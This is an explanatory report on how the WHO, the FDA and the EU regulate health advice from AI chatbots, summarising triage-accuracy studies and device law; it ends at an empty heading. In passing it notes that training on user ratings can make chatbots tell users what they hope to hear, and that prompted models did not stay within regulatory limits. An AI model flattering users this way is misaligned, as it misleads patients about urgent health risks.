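# How health advice from AI chatbots is regulated: WHO guidance, FDA decision-support rules and the EU AI Act

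## Wrong health advice from chatbots, and what the WHO asked governments to do

People ask general chatbots about symptoms, test results and medicines, and some of the answers are wrong. These chatbots are consumer AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that take questions on any subject and that their makers do not sell for a medical purpose. By OpenAI's count, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions, according to RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards*. Three sets of rules are relevant to such advice: guidance for governments from the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations; guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software that helps with clinical decisions; and the European Union's AI Act, together with its law on medical devices. Software can legally count as a medical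 device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent or otherwise manage disease, but this test is hard to apply to general chatbots because they answer questions on any subject.

Since January 2026 some of the same companies have also offered health versions that can read a user's medical records. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January, as NDTV (2026) reported, and Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare a few days later. (The 40 million figure sometimes turns up attached to ChatGPT Health, for instance in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). It almost certainly belongs to ChatGPT as a whole.)

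A language model builds an answer by predicting one word after another from patterns in its training text. Developers then have people rank its answers and train it further to produce the kind they rate highly. Neither step guarantees that an answer is true or that it applies to the person asking. WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) cites a study in which models summarising a simple set of facts invented details between 3% and 27% of the time, though the models tested were from 2023. A correct answer can also omit an important warning, often because the user never mentioned a symptom and was not asked about it. People like to hear that they are fine, so training on their ratings can make a model more likely to tell users what they hope to hear.

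ECRI, an independent patient safety organisation, ranked AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026 in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. It noted that regulators do not treat these tools as medical devices. *Chatbot caution*, from Today's Medical Developments, lists ECRI's examples, which include wrong diagnoses, needless tests and invented body parts. The ranking, which Wicklund (2026) reported on 22 January, is an expert judgement about what deserves attention and does not include an error rate. It covers only general chatbots. ECRI excluded products built for health, including ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

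### What tests of chatbots have found

Most tests give a model a written case and mark its answer. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) also tested people using the models. The Oxford-led study randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to work through medical scenarios with either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. They left out details the model needed and did not reliably pick the right suggestion from those it offered. Newer models have replaced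 all three and may ask better questions, but because accuracy was lost in the exchange between user and model, a higher score for a model tested alone would not show that the problem is fixed.

The most widely reported test of a current health product concerns triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after its launch, when it ran on a small version of GPT-5. Doctors wrote 60 short cases, each presented in 16 variants that changed the patient's race or gender, added a remark playing down the symptoms, or added an obstacle to getting care. The tool had to choose a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

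The chatbot did best in the middle of the urgency scale, where the right answer was a doctor's visit within weeks and 93% of its answers were correct. For the least urgent cases, 65% of its answers recommended an unnecessary doctor's visit. For the most urgent cases, it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department in 33 of 64 answers (52%), a figure reported by newspapers around the world.

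The 33 errors came from just two scenarios. Twenty-eight concerned an asthma attack that was not settling with an inhaler, and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate set of textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), the tool recommended the emergency department all 128 times. Pooling the two sets lowers the rate of under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the doctors thought right, to 17%. Like the 52% figure, this rate depends on the mix of cases.

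In the same test, where two adjacent answers were both acceptable, 13% of answers shifted when a remark played down the symptoms, compared with 3% without the remark. The tool's suicide alerts were also erratic. For a patient who had identified a method, the alert appeared in all 16 variants when the case gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal-looking clinical detail such as laboratory values and vital signs. For a patient with suicidal thoughts but no identified method, whose antidepressants had failed, the alert appeared in all 16 variants that included such data.

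In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then examined how much of the 52% came from the exam format. They gave the basic versions of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time when they saw the original wording and had to choose a letter. With the cases rewritten as a patient might put them, the rate was 21% when the models had to choose a letter and 50% when they answered in ordinary prose.

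All of those prose "failures" were advice to see someone the same day, usually with instructions about when to go to the emergency department instead. The scoring had no letter for same-day care, so these answers were recorded as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who audited a sample of the answers rated most of them safe and disagreed that the asthma case required an emergency department. This considerably weakens the headline claim. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the team could not test it (OpenAI did not offer it in their region) and one physician's audit is weak evidence of safety. An earlier version of the paper claimed that natural wording improves the models' performance, but the team withdrew that claim when a fuller test contradicted it. Newer models have since superseded all six that were tested.

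A chatbot's stated confidence does not help identify its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a test, dated April 2026, that used 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was 23 times, and reported high confidence each time. They also reported high confidence in about 96% of all their ratings. Several of these chatbots have newer versions.

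There is also evidence of benefit, mostly on a simpler task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), posted in October, reports a randomised trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. Participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an assistant that took them through set steps. Those who used the structured assistants were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive and similarly safe. The trial shows that a purpose-built assistant worked better than a plain chatbot. Because every group used AI, it cannot show whether either works better than writing a list of questions without AI. The researchers also did not measure whether the appointments went better.

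Doctors make mistakes with these tools too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 46 licensed physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with help from a model. Nobody told them beforehand that some of its answers and citations were wrong. Their accuracy rose, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. This tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, called automation bias, matters for the law because a clinician's judgement is supposed to be the safeguard.

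### One question, three products

A 55-year-old man who feels tightness in his chest late in the evening might want to know whether he can wait until morning. He could ask a general chatbot that carries a notice that it does not give medical advice, open a symptom checker that its maker sells for such questions, or call his doctor, who types his details into a tool sold to clinicians.

All three products could run on the same underlying model and give the same answer. Based on the evidence from January 2026, that answer would probably err towards caution. In 64 answers to the heart cases among the 60, ChatGPT Health never understated the urgency and overstated it in 22. This is somewhat reassuring, but those cases were clearly written, and a frightened patient may describe symptoms badly or leave out arm pain.

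Yet the law may treat the three products differently, because whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, not its accuracy. Regulators look at what the maker says the product is for, though in the United States they may also consider other evidence. A general chatbot can therefore fall outside device law even if it is more accurate than a symptom checker whose maker has to prove that it works. WHO quotes one regulator as saying that language models are unlikely to count as devices if they are aimed only at general purposes and their developers make no medical claims, but probably do count if a developer adapts or directs them to medical purposes.

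Lawyers therefore read a notice such as "not medical advice" as both a warning to users and a statement about intended use. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, even though the product can read a person's medical records.

### The WHO guidance of January 2024

WHO released its guidance on 18 January 2024, two years before those products existed. It covers what WHO calls large multimodal models (LMMs), generative AI models that take in text, images or other data and can produce many kinds of output. WHO wrote it "to assist Member States", which don't have to adopt it. The guidance makes more than 40 recommendations, according to the news release that HIFA reposted as *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* (2024). They are binding only where a country writes them into law or a buyer writes them into a contract.

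WHO sorts the health uses of large multi-modal models (LMMs) into five groups: diagnosis and clinical care, patient-guided use, clerical work, the training of doctors and nurses, and research, including drug development. False or incomplete output is a risk in nearly all of them. In clinical care, WHO also warns of biased training data, automation bias, the gradual loss of doctors' skills, and patients being unable to realistically refuse AI once it is part of ordinary practice. For health systems, its concerns are cost, unequal access, cyberattacks, and dependence on models that a company may stop maintaining.

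The man with chest tightness belongs in the patient-guided group. WHO expected people to use LMMs in place of a search engine, including to diagnose themselves before seeing a doctor. It also foresaw virtual health assistants that would use a person's own data to answer questions and triage symptoms. Companies launched products much like this in 2026. WHO also thought the models could match patients with clinical trials.

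WHO pointed out that a layperson has no basis for challenging a wrong answer and may have nothing to compare it with except another chatbot. Chatbots can also persuade people through conversation, and WHO cites a Belgian man with anxiety who killed himself after six weeks of intensive exchanges with one. People also type in private medical details that the company may keep or disclose, and they may stop seeing doctors. WHO adds a harm it calls epistemic injustice, which here means that a model fails to recognise an experience missing from its training data, so a patient's own account of an illness is disregarded. People with disabilities are especially exposed to this.

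The last item on WHO's list is care delivered outside the health system. A company can offer a chatbot to the public without involving a clinic or hospital. In 2024, WHO placed such products in a "grey zone" between clinical applications, which regulators examine closely, and "wellness" applications, which they mostly leave alone.

#### Who should do what

The WHO divides the duties among three parties. A developer builds the underlying model, a provider adapts it to a particular service, and a deployer puts the service into use. For the clinician's tool, these could be an AI company, a medical software firm and a hospital. The maker of the symptom checker would probably be both provider and deployer, using another company's model. For a general chatbot, one company usually fills all three roles.

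| Party | Main duties in WHO's guidance |
|---|---|
| Developer | Use lawfully collected, up-to-date training data and be open about it; involve patients and clinicians in the design; test for foreseeable failures |
| Provider | Share with the developer the burden of proving that the service works; carry a heavier regulatory burden the further the service departs from the original model |
| Deployer | Keep the service out of settings that do not suit it; state known risks outside the fine print; suspend or withdraw it where necessary |

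Responsibility is split this way because each party should answer for what only it can control. For example, a hospital cannot fix training data it has never seen, while a developer cannot know every ward where its model will be used.

According to WHO, a developer that doesn't want its model used for health can refuse to license it for health applications. If the public uses the model directly, the developer can block health questions, or attach a clear warning to any answer containing medical information and direct the user to suitable help. WHO holds that a developer that does none of this, or that wants people to use its model for health, takes on specific responsibilities. A general notice in the terms of service would seem to fall short, because the warning has to come with the answer.

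#### What governments should do

WHO's central recommendation is that governments, as far as their resources permit, assign a regulator to assess and approve LMMs and applications intended for use in health care or medicine. The burden of proof would fall on the companies. WHO repeats its 2021 advice that evidence should come from prospective randomised trials, not just from running a system on existing data in a laboratory. By that standard, most of the triage tests above would be weak evidence for or against chatbots. Where a decision-support tool has not yet been approved, WHO wants experimental use limited to authorised trials or regulatory "sandboxes", in which officials supervise testing in real clinics. It also asks governments to identify products in the grey zone, set common standards for them and ban those that fail to meet the standards.

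Much depends on the word "intended" there, and WHO did not settle how broadly to read it. It makes no recommendation on whether regulators should assess every general-purpose model regardless of use, or only the largest ones. Its experts feared that rules for all models might entrench the biggest companies, which can best afford to comply. WHO also cites a view that chatbots giving medical advice probably already count as devices under EU and US standards, alongside the regulator's statement that general models without medical claims probably do not. These positions are compatible if "giving medical advice" means being sold for that purpose, but they conflict if it covers any chatbot that answers a question about chest pain.

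A model's answers can change after it is approved for sale, and people find uses for it that nobody planned. WHO therefore also asks governments to require independent audits and impact assessments after release whenever a company deploys an LMM on a large scale. Auditors would publish the results, broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Unlike the recommendation on approval, this one depends on scale and does not mention medical intent, so it could cover a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

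WHO wants people harmed by AI to be able to claim compensation even when it is hard to divide blame among the developer, provider and deployer. It discusses three ways to do this. Courts could presume that a company's breach of duty caused the harm once the victim has shown the breach and a likely link to the AI's performance. WHO took this idea from a proposed EU directive that the European Commission has since withdrawn. Governments could also impose strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault, though this might discourage useful products. Or they could set up no-fault compensation funds like those some countries use for vaccine injuries. WHO noted that in the United States, a patient who asks a chatbot directly may recover nothing, because professional liability rules do not cover AI systems and product liability law has exceptions.

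WHO promised to update the guidance as the technology developed. Its web page on the subject, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*, still lists the guidance under the same title. Governments have been slow to act on the liability advice in particular. WHO's European office surveyed the 53 countries in its region for *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025), and 50 replied. Four had liability standards for AI in health, and 43 named legal uncertainty as a barrier to using it.

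## When US law treats health software as a medical device

Two provisions of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act determine whether the FDA can regulate health software as a medical device. Section 201(h) defines a device, and Section 520(o), which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016, excludes certain kinds of software from that definition. Software that does not meet the definition in the first place needs no exclusion. The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so one app can contain both device and non-device functions.

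### Step one: does the software meet the definition?

Section 201(h), which the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes in a footnote, covers an instrument, machine or "other similar or related article" intended for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body, though that second category rarely matters for a chatbot.

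Under the regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), "intended" refers to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA infers this intent from outward evidence and need not accept the company's own account of it. That evidence includes what the company says in labels, advertising or conversation, and how it designs and distributes the product. It can also include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it never advertised.

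When the FDA revised its intended use rule in 2021, companies asked it to consider only promotional claims as evidence of a product's intended use. The FDA refused, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes long-awaited intended use rule*. *Four Ways FDA's New Intended Use Regulations* (2021), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the agency as reserving the right to consider "any relevant source of evidence", including circumstantial evidence.

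Under the regulation, if the FDA has already cleared, approved or exempted a device, it cannot conclude that the maker intends an off-label use solely because the maker knows that health care providers use the device that way. As worded, this protection does not cover the maker of a chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed and that patients use themselves. OpenAI knows its chatbot is used for health advice, since it has published a figure showing that tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every day.

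The regulation treats known use only as possible evidence of intent, so this knowledge doesn't necessarily make ChatGPT a device. A stricter reading would probably make search engines devices too.

There is more evidence of intent for ChatGPT Health. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, reports that OpenAI promises the product will help people understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI also says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, which is evidence against that intent. The FDA would have to weigh the two statements, but the article's position is that health AI chatbots are already medical devices under the law.

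### Step two: does the Cures Act exclude it?

The Cures Act excludes five kinds of software function from the definition of a medical device: administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support (CDS). CDS software helps someone decide about diagnosis, treatment or prevention. It is excluded only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E), in which case the FDA calls it Non-Device CDS. The examples below come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on interpreting the criteria.

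| Criterion, in plain words | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Uses routine vital signs taken at a clinic visit | Analyses a heart tracing to detect an abnormal rhythm |
| 2. It works with medical information about the patient or other accepted medical information | Uses a potassium result from the patient's record | Suggests a diagnosis using information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources |
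| 3. It supports a health professional with recommendations | Ranks treatment options for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | Calculates insulin doses for a patient with diabetes |
| 4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation | Lists treatments for kidney failure, with the guideline behind them and how the patient matches it | Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies behind the ranking |

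Each example in the middle column escapes device law only if the software also meets the other three criteria.

Under the first criterion, an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a chatbot function intended to assess a user's photo of a mole would fail that criterion. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two.

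The second criterion could be hard for language models to meet. The FDA expects medical information to come from, or at least be supported by, "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. A developer can make a model retrieve and cite such sources, but the model's training text will usually include much else, and the guidance does not explain how to treat this mix. The FDA presented the 2026 revision as part of its AI policy, but the document mentions AI only briefly, as one method that a developer might describe to users.

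The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what information the software needs, how they built and tested it, what data they relied on and what is missing for the patient in question. Developers may use other methods if a clinician can still check the reasoning. Aneesh Deoras of the agency's digital health centre said at a town hall in March that software using a large language model may meet this criterion (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). He did not say whether links to sources would be enough.

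Software that fails the four criteria loses this exclusion, but it is a device only if it also meets the definition in step one. The guidance gives the example of software that analyses images of people's retinas to control entry to a building. This software is not a device because its intended purpose is not medical.

One sentence in the guidance seems to contradict this. The FDA writes that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". In context, these are recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease, so the sentence most naturally describes software whose medical purpose is already established. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot that answers questions on any subject has that purpose. The guidance also can't change the statute, since it does not bind the FDA or anyone else.

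Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring an excluded software function back under regulation. To do so, the Secretary must give notice, allow a period for comment, and find that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the 2026 guidance changed

The FDA published its first final guidance on the criteria in September 2022. It replaced that version on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, but the statute stayed the same. It reissued the new version on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to urgent decisions.

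In 2022 the FDA said that software was a device if it offered one specific answer rather than a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a particular disease. Developers objected that good practice sometimes leaves only one sensible option, according to the law firm Covington's analysis of the revision. In those cases, a tool that had to offer alternatives would list treatments that no doctor should choose.

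Software that gives only one recommendation fails criterion 3 and is a device. However, the FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Examples include a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, and a tool that suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

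Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device", but the difference between exclusion by Congress and enforcement discretion matters to a company. An excluded product stays outside device law unless the government goes through a formal process to bring it back, whereas enforcement discretion is a policy that the FDA can withdraw, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The FDA also has not defined "clinically appropriate", so developers must judge for themselves when only one recommendation qualifies.

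The second change concerns urgency. In 2022 the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions failed criterion 3, even though that criterion does not mention time. It now considers urgency under criterion 4, on the grounds that a clinician in a hurry cannot check the software's reasoning. This is easier to square with the statute, but it makes little practical difference because software must meet all four criteria anyway. (Several examples at the end of the guidance still list urgency under both.)

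#### Tonight's risk and next year's

The FDA gives two versions of a heart-risk tool as examples. Both use a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP, and give the result to a health professional. The FDA will not enforce device requirements if the tool predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events, but a tool that predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours "would remain the focus of FDA's oversight".

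The inputs are the same, and the 24-hour version might even be more accurate, but it gives a doctor less time to question it. A doctor who receives a long-term score can look up the studies behind it, order another test and discuss the result with the patient, whereas a warning about the next 24 hours may call for immediate action.

At the town hall, Deoras said that the 24-hour score fails criterion 4 because the clinician lacks time to consider its basis, but that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails. Even software for intensive care can be Non-Device CDS if the decision it supports is not urgent. The FDA has given no time cut-off, and Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear what period a prediction must cover to avoid review.

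The FDA attributes this approach to concern about automation bias, in which people can follow a wrong suggestion or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The agency says both tendencies get worse when there is little time to consider other information. If the clinician simply accepts the output, the patient has neither an independent medical judgement nor the protection of regulatory review.

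The FDA cites thin evidence, and Cooley criticises the agency for relying on a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. More recent work, including the experiment on physicians' decisions about skin conditions, supports the general concern. But the skin conditions were not emergencies, so the experiment does not show that urgency makes the bias worse. The experiment also raises a doubt about the new leniency towards single answers, since a clinician who sees only one option has less to compare it with.

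### Why a consumer chatbot cannot use the exclusion

Criterion 3 covers only recommendations to a health care professional, so software that advises patients cannot use the CDS exclusion, however well it explains its recommendations. At the town hall, Deoras said that ultrasound software fails the criterion if it makes recommendations to the patient, even when the patient is using the device under medical supervision.

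FDA drafts from before 2022 proposed a more lenient policy of enforcement discretion for some patient-facing decision support, according to Covington, but the agency dropped the proposal from its 2022 guidance and did not restore it in 2026. It instead refers developers of patient tools to other policies, including one on mobile medical apps that it planned to revise in the 2026 fiscal year. In August 2026 it returned to patient-facing decision support in a discussion paper.

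The FDA's policy on general wellness products, also revised on 6 January, gives software another possible way to avoid regulation as a device. The Cures Act already excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under the policy, the FDA also does not apply device requirements to low-risk products that connect healthy habits with certain chronic conditions. For example, an app may say that a balanced diet can help people live well with type 2 diabetes. The 2026 version also allows some wearables to estimate blood pressure or blood glucose, provided the results are solely for wellness.

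The general wellness policy could cover a chatbot feature that plans meals or tracks sleep. It fits a general chatbot poorly, because it applies only to products with no intended uses beyond wellness, and it fits advice about chest pain even less well. The FDA says a product is not a general wellness product if it refers to specific diseases, prompts particular clinical action or gives treatment guidance. This seems hard to reconcile with the diabetes example, which the FDA allows because it concerns lifestyle. A wellness product may suggest seeing a professional, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will be told to seek advice but not why.

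#### What the FDA's commissioner said about ChatGPT

Marty Makary, who announced the two revised guidances as FDA commissioner, went further that day in a Fox Business television interview, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He said companies whose software is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation. He put ChatGPT and Google in that category and said of them, "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the FDA would not shut such a tool down over one inaccurate result but would guard against "major safety concerns".

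Makary's remarks are good evidence of how the agency meant to use its resources in January 2026, but weak evidence of what the law requires. He made them the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The CDS guidance does not mention ChatGPT, and neither section 201(h) nor the CDS exclusion contains a general exception for software that provides information to the public. Saying that a swollen leg can be a sign of a blood clot is providing information, while telling a particular user that their leg probably has one is much closer to diagnosis. A chatbot can move from one to the other in one conversation.

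#### General models can produce device-like advice

In 2025 Gary Weissman and colleagues published *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* in npj Digital Medicine. They tested how easily general models give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates as a medical device. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for Non-Device CDS and told them to stay within those criteria. In some runs they added the agency's examples. They then asked the models for advice on preventive care and medical emergencies.

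When asked about preventive care, GPT-4 and Llama 3 both stayed within the limits. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's amounted to device-like decision support, typically a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction. When the prompts were written as if by a desperate intern who needed a specific answer, 36% to 80% of responses were device-like, depending on the model and the instructions.

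The advice was generally sound medicine, and it would be strange to want a chatbot to withhold the advice to use an adrenaline injector from someone watching a friend go into anaphylaxis. But the study shows that instructions did not reliably keep a general model within a regulatory category. Newer models have replaced the two tested and may follow such instructions better. The researchers also used the FDA's 2022 interpretation. Since January 2026, the FDA has been willing to overlook some single recommendations to clinicians, but not urgent ones.

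The finding doesn't by itself make either model a device. But if a company knows its model regularly produces specific diagnoses and doesn't change the design, it may find it harder to argue that it never intended them.

### The three products under both steps

The tool the doctor uses for the man with chest tightness meets the definition in step one, because its maker sells it to help with diagnosis. In step two, it would satisfy criterion 1 if the doctor types in symptoms and does not upload a heart tracing. It could also satisfy criteria 2 and 3 by drawing on accepted sources and listing possibilities.

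Criterion 4 is the obstacle. The FDA lists software that identifies patients who may be having a heart attack as a device, even when it works only from written reports and laboratory results. A function intended to answer the doctor's question that evening would therefore probably need to comply with device law, while one that estimates the man's ten-year risk might not. It is less clear whether device law applies when the maker sells a general diagnostic tool and a doctor uses it in an emergency. The maker could state that the tool is not for urgent decisions, but the FDA could weigh that statement against the product's design and what the company knows about how doctors use it.

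The symptom checker also passes step one fairly clearly if its maker sells it to help people work out what is wrong with them. The CDS exclusion doesn't cover it because its user is a patient. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the device rules against it. Covington notes that the agency exercises this discretion over some symptom checkers but regulates other patient decision support, with an uncertain boundary between the two. The FDA seems unlikely to exercise discretion over a checker that tells a man with chest tightness whether he can wait until morning.

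Whether a general chatbot is a device at all is unsettled. The maker would point to its notice that the product does not give medical advice and to the chatbot's many other uses. The FDA could point to the company's knowledge of how people use it and to any features built for health, so its case would be stronger against ChatGPT Health than against ordinary ChatGPT. If the FDA concluded that either was a device when it advised the man about his chest, the CDS exclusion would not apply, and the maker would be relying on the agency to choose not to enforce its rules.

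## How EU law separates general chatbots from medical AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It does not determine which software is medical, and for health products it relies mostly on older law. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, an AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a third-party check before sale. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) is one of those laws, so the analysis has to start with whether the MDR covers the software.

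### Intended purpose under the MDR

The MDR covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease. Article 2(12) defines this "intended purpose" by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the clinical evaluation. Unlike the US rule, this definition does not mention the product's design or known use. According to a recital, software for general purposes is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

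The EU's Court of Justice read the MDR's predecessor in much the same way in *Brain Products* (2012). BioSemi sold a system that recorded the brain's electrical activity and said it was not for medical use. A competitor argued that the system still needed certification as a medical device. The court held that it didn't need certification if the manufacturer had not intended it for medical purposes. On that reasoning, ChatGPT would not become a medical device in the EU just because many people ask it health questions.

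Still, "statements" is a broad term that includes advertising. If a company advertised its chatbot as a way to find out what is wrong with you, the advertisement would count as evidence of a medical purpose, and a disclaimer in the terms of service would be weak protection.

Health versions of chatbots are harder to classify. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses, and its maker intends it for that purpose. A chatbot that reads someone's medical records and interprets their test results is closer to that software than to an encyclopaedia. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the EU when it launched the product in January 2026.

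### Rule 11

The MDR has four classes of device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices declare compliance themselves. Software in the higher classes needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks certain products against EU law before they are sold.

Rule 11 in Annex VIII puts software in class IIa if it provides information used for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Read literally, the rule would put much of this software in class III, because many missed diagnoses could be fatal. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, makes the rule less strict by also basing the class on how much the software contributes to the decision. In a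 critical situation, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the next clinical step is in IIb, and software that only informs the decision is in IIa. A notified body must assess software in all three classes.

EU law has no equivalent of the US exclusion for clinicians' tools. The program that lists kidney-failure treatments, which can fall outside US device law, would normally be at least class IIa in the EU. Rule 11 applies whether the user is a doctor or a patient. EU law is therefore stricter than US law on software sold for medical decisions, but its definition of intended purpose gives regulators fewer grounds to act against a general chatbot.

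Software that was in class I under the old directive can stay on sale without this check until the end of 2028 if its maker applied to a notified body by May 2024 and has not significantly changed it. That may include some symptom checkers.

### When medical software becomes high-risk AI

Under Rule 11, a notified body must assess most diagnostic software, so most of this software that uses AI also meets the test in Article 6(1). Even class IIa, the second-lowest class under the MDR, is enough.

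The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use training and test data of suitable quality, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state, but the Act sets no minimum score. These duties and the MDR's requirement for clinical evidence are the EU rules that most directly address false health answers, and they apply only to products that are already classified as high-risk.

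A system can also be high-risk because Annex III of the AI Act lists its use, even if it is not a medical device. One entry covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances and other emergency services, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Software that ranks patients in an emergency department clearly falls under this entry.

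It is less clear whether a consumer app that tells one person to go to hospital is an emergency triage system. Annex III lists emergency triage under access to essential services, which suggests the entry covers systems that decide who gets help first. But people use the word "triage" for both tasks, and a wrong answer can delay care in either. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people. Assessing someone's health from their personal data would probably count as profiling. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on high-risk classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

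### What a general chatbot faces

A general chatbot with no medical purpose normally falls outside both categories. Three other parts of the AI Act are relevant to it.

The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini as examples. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but these duties don't require the model to answer medical questions correctly.

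Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines to include effects on public health. But the Commission's code of practice, which developers can sign to show compliance, names four risks for special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary medical errors are not among them. Signatories must consider public health when they look for other risks, so a pattern of bad advice to millions of people could count as a systemic risk. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system directly or indirectly causes. Of the rules for general-purpose models, this one probably covers false health answers most directly, though it applies only after somebody has been hurt.

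Article 50 of the AI Act requires the company behind a chatbot to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule could stop someone from mistaking a chatbot for a nurse, but it doesn't prevent the chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that takes a general chatbot and offers it for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to triage patients could therefore take on these duties. A man who asks the same chatbot about his own symptoms does not trigger Article 25, because the Act does not treat private individuals as deployers when they use AI for personal purposes.

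A 2026 amendment specifies that the original company must give the new provider adequate technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A notice ruling out medical use can therefore protect a chatbot's maker both by shaping the chatbot's intended purpose and by releasing the maker from this duty.

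The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also shows that EU legislators can regulate general systems by what they foreseeably do. It bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems whose makers never intended this if the result is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and the systems lack adequate safeguards. Neither the MDR nor the AI Act has a comparable rule for medical advice.

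### The three products under EU rules

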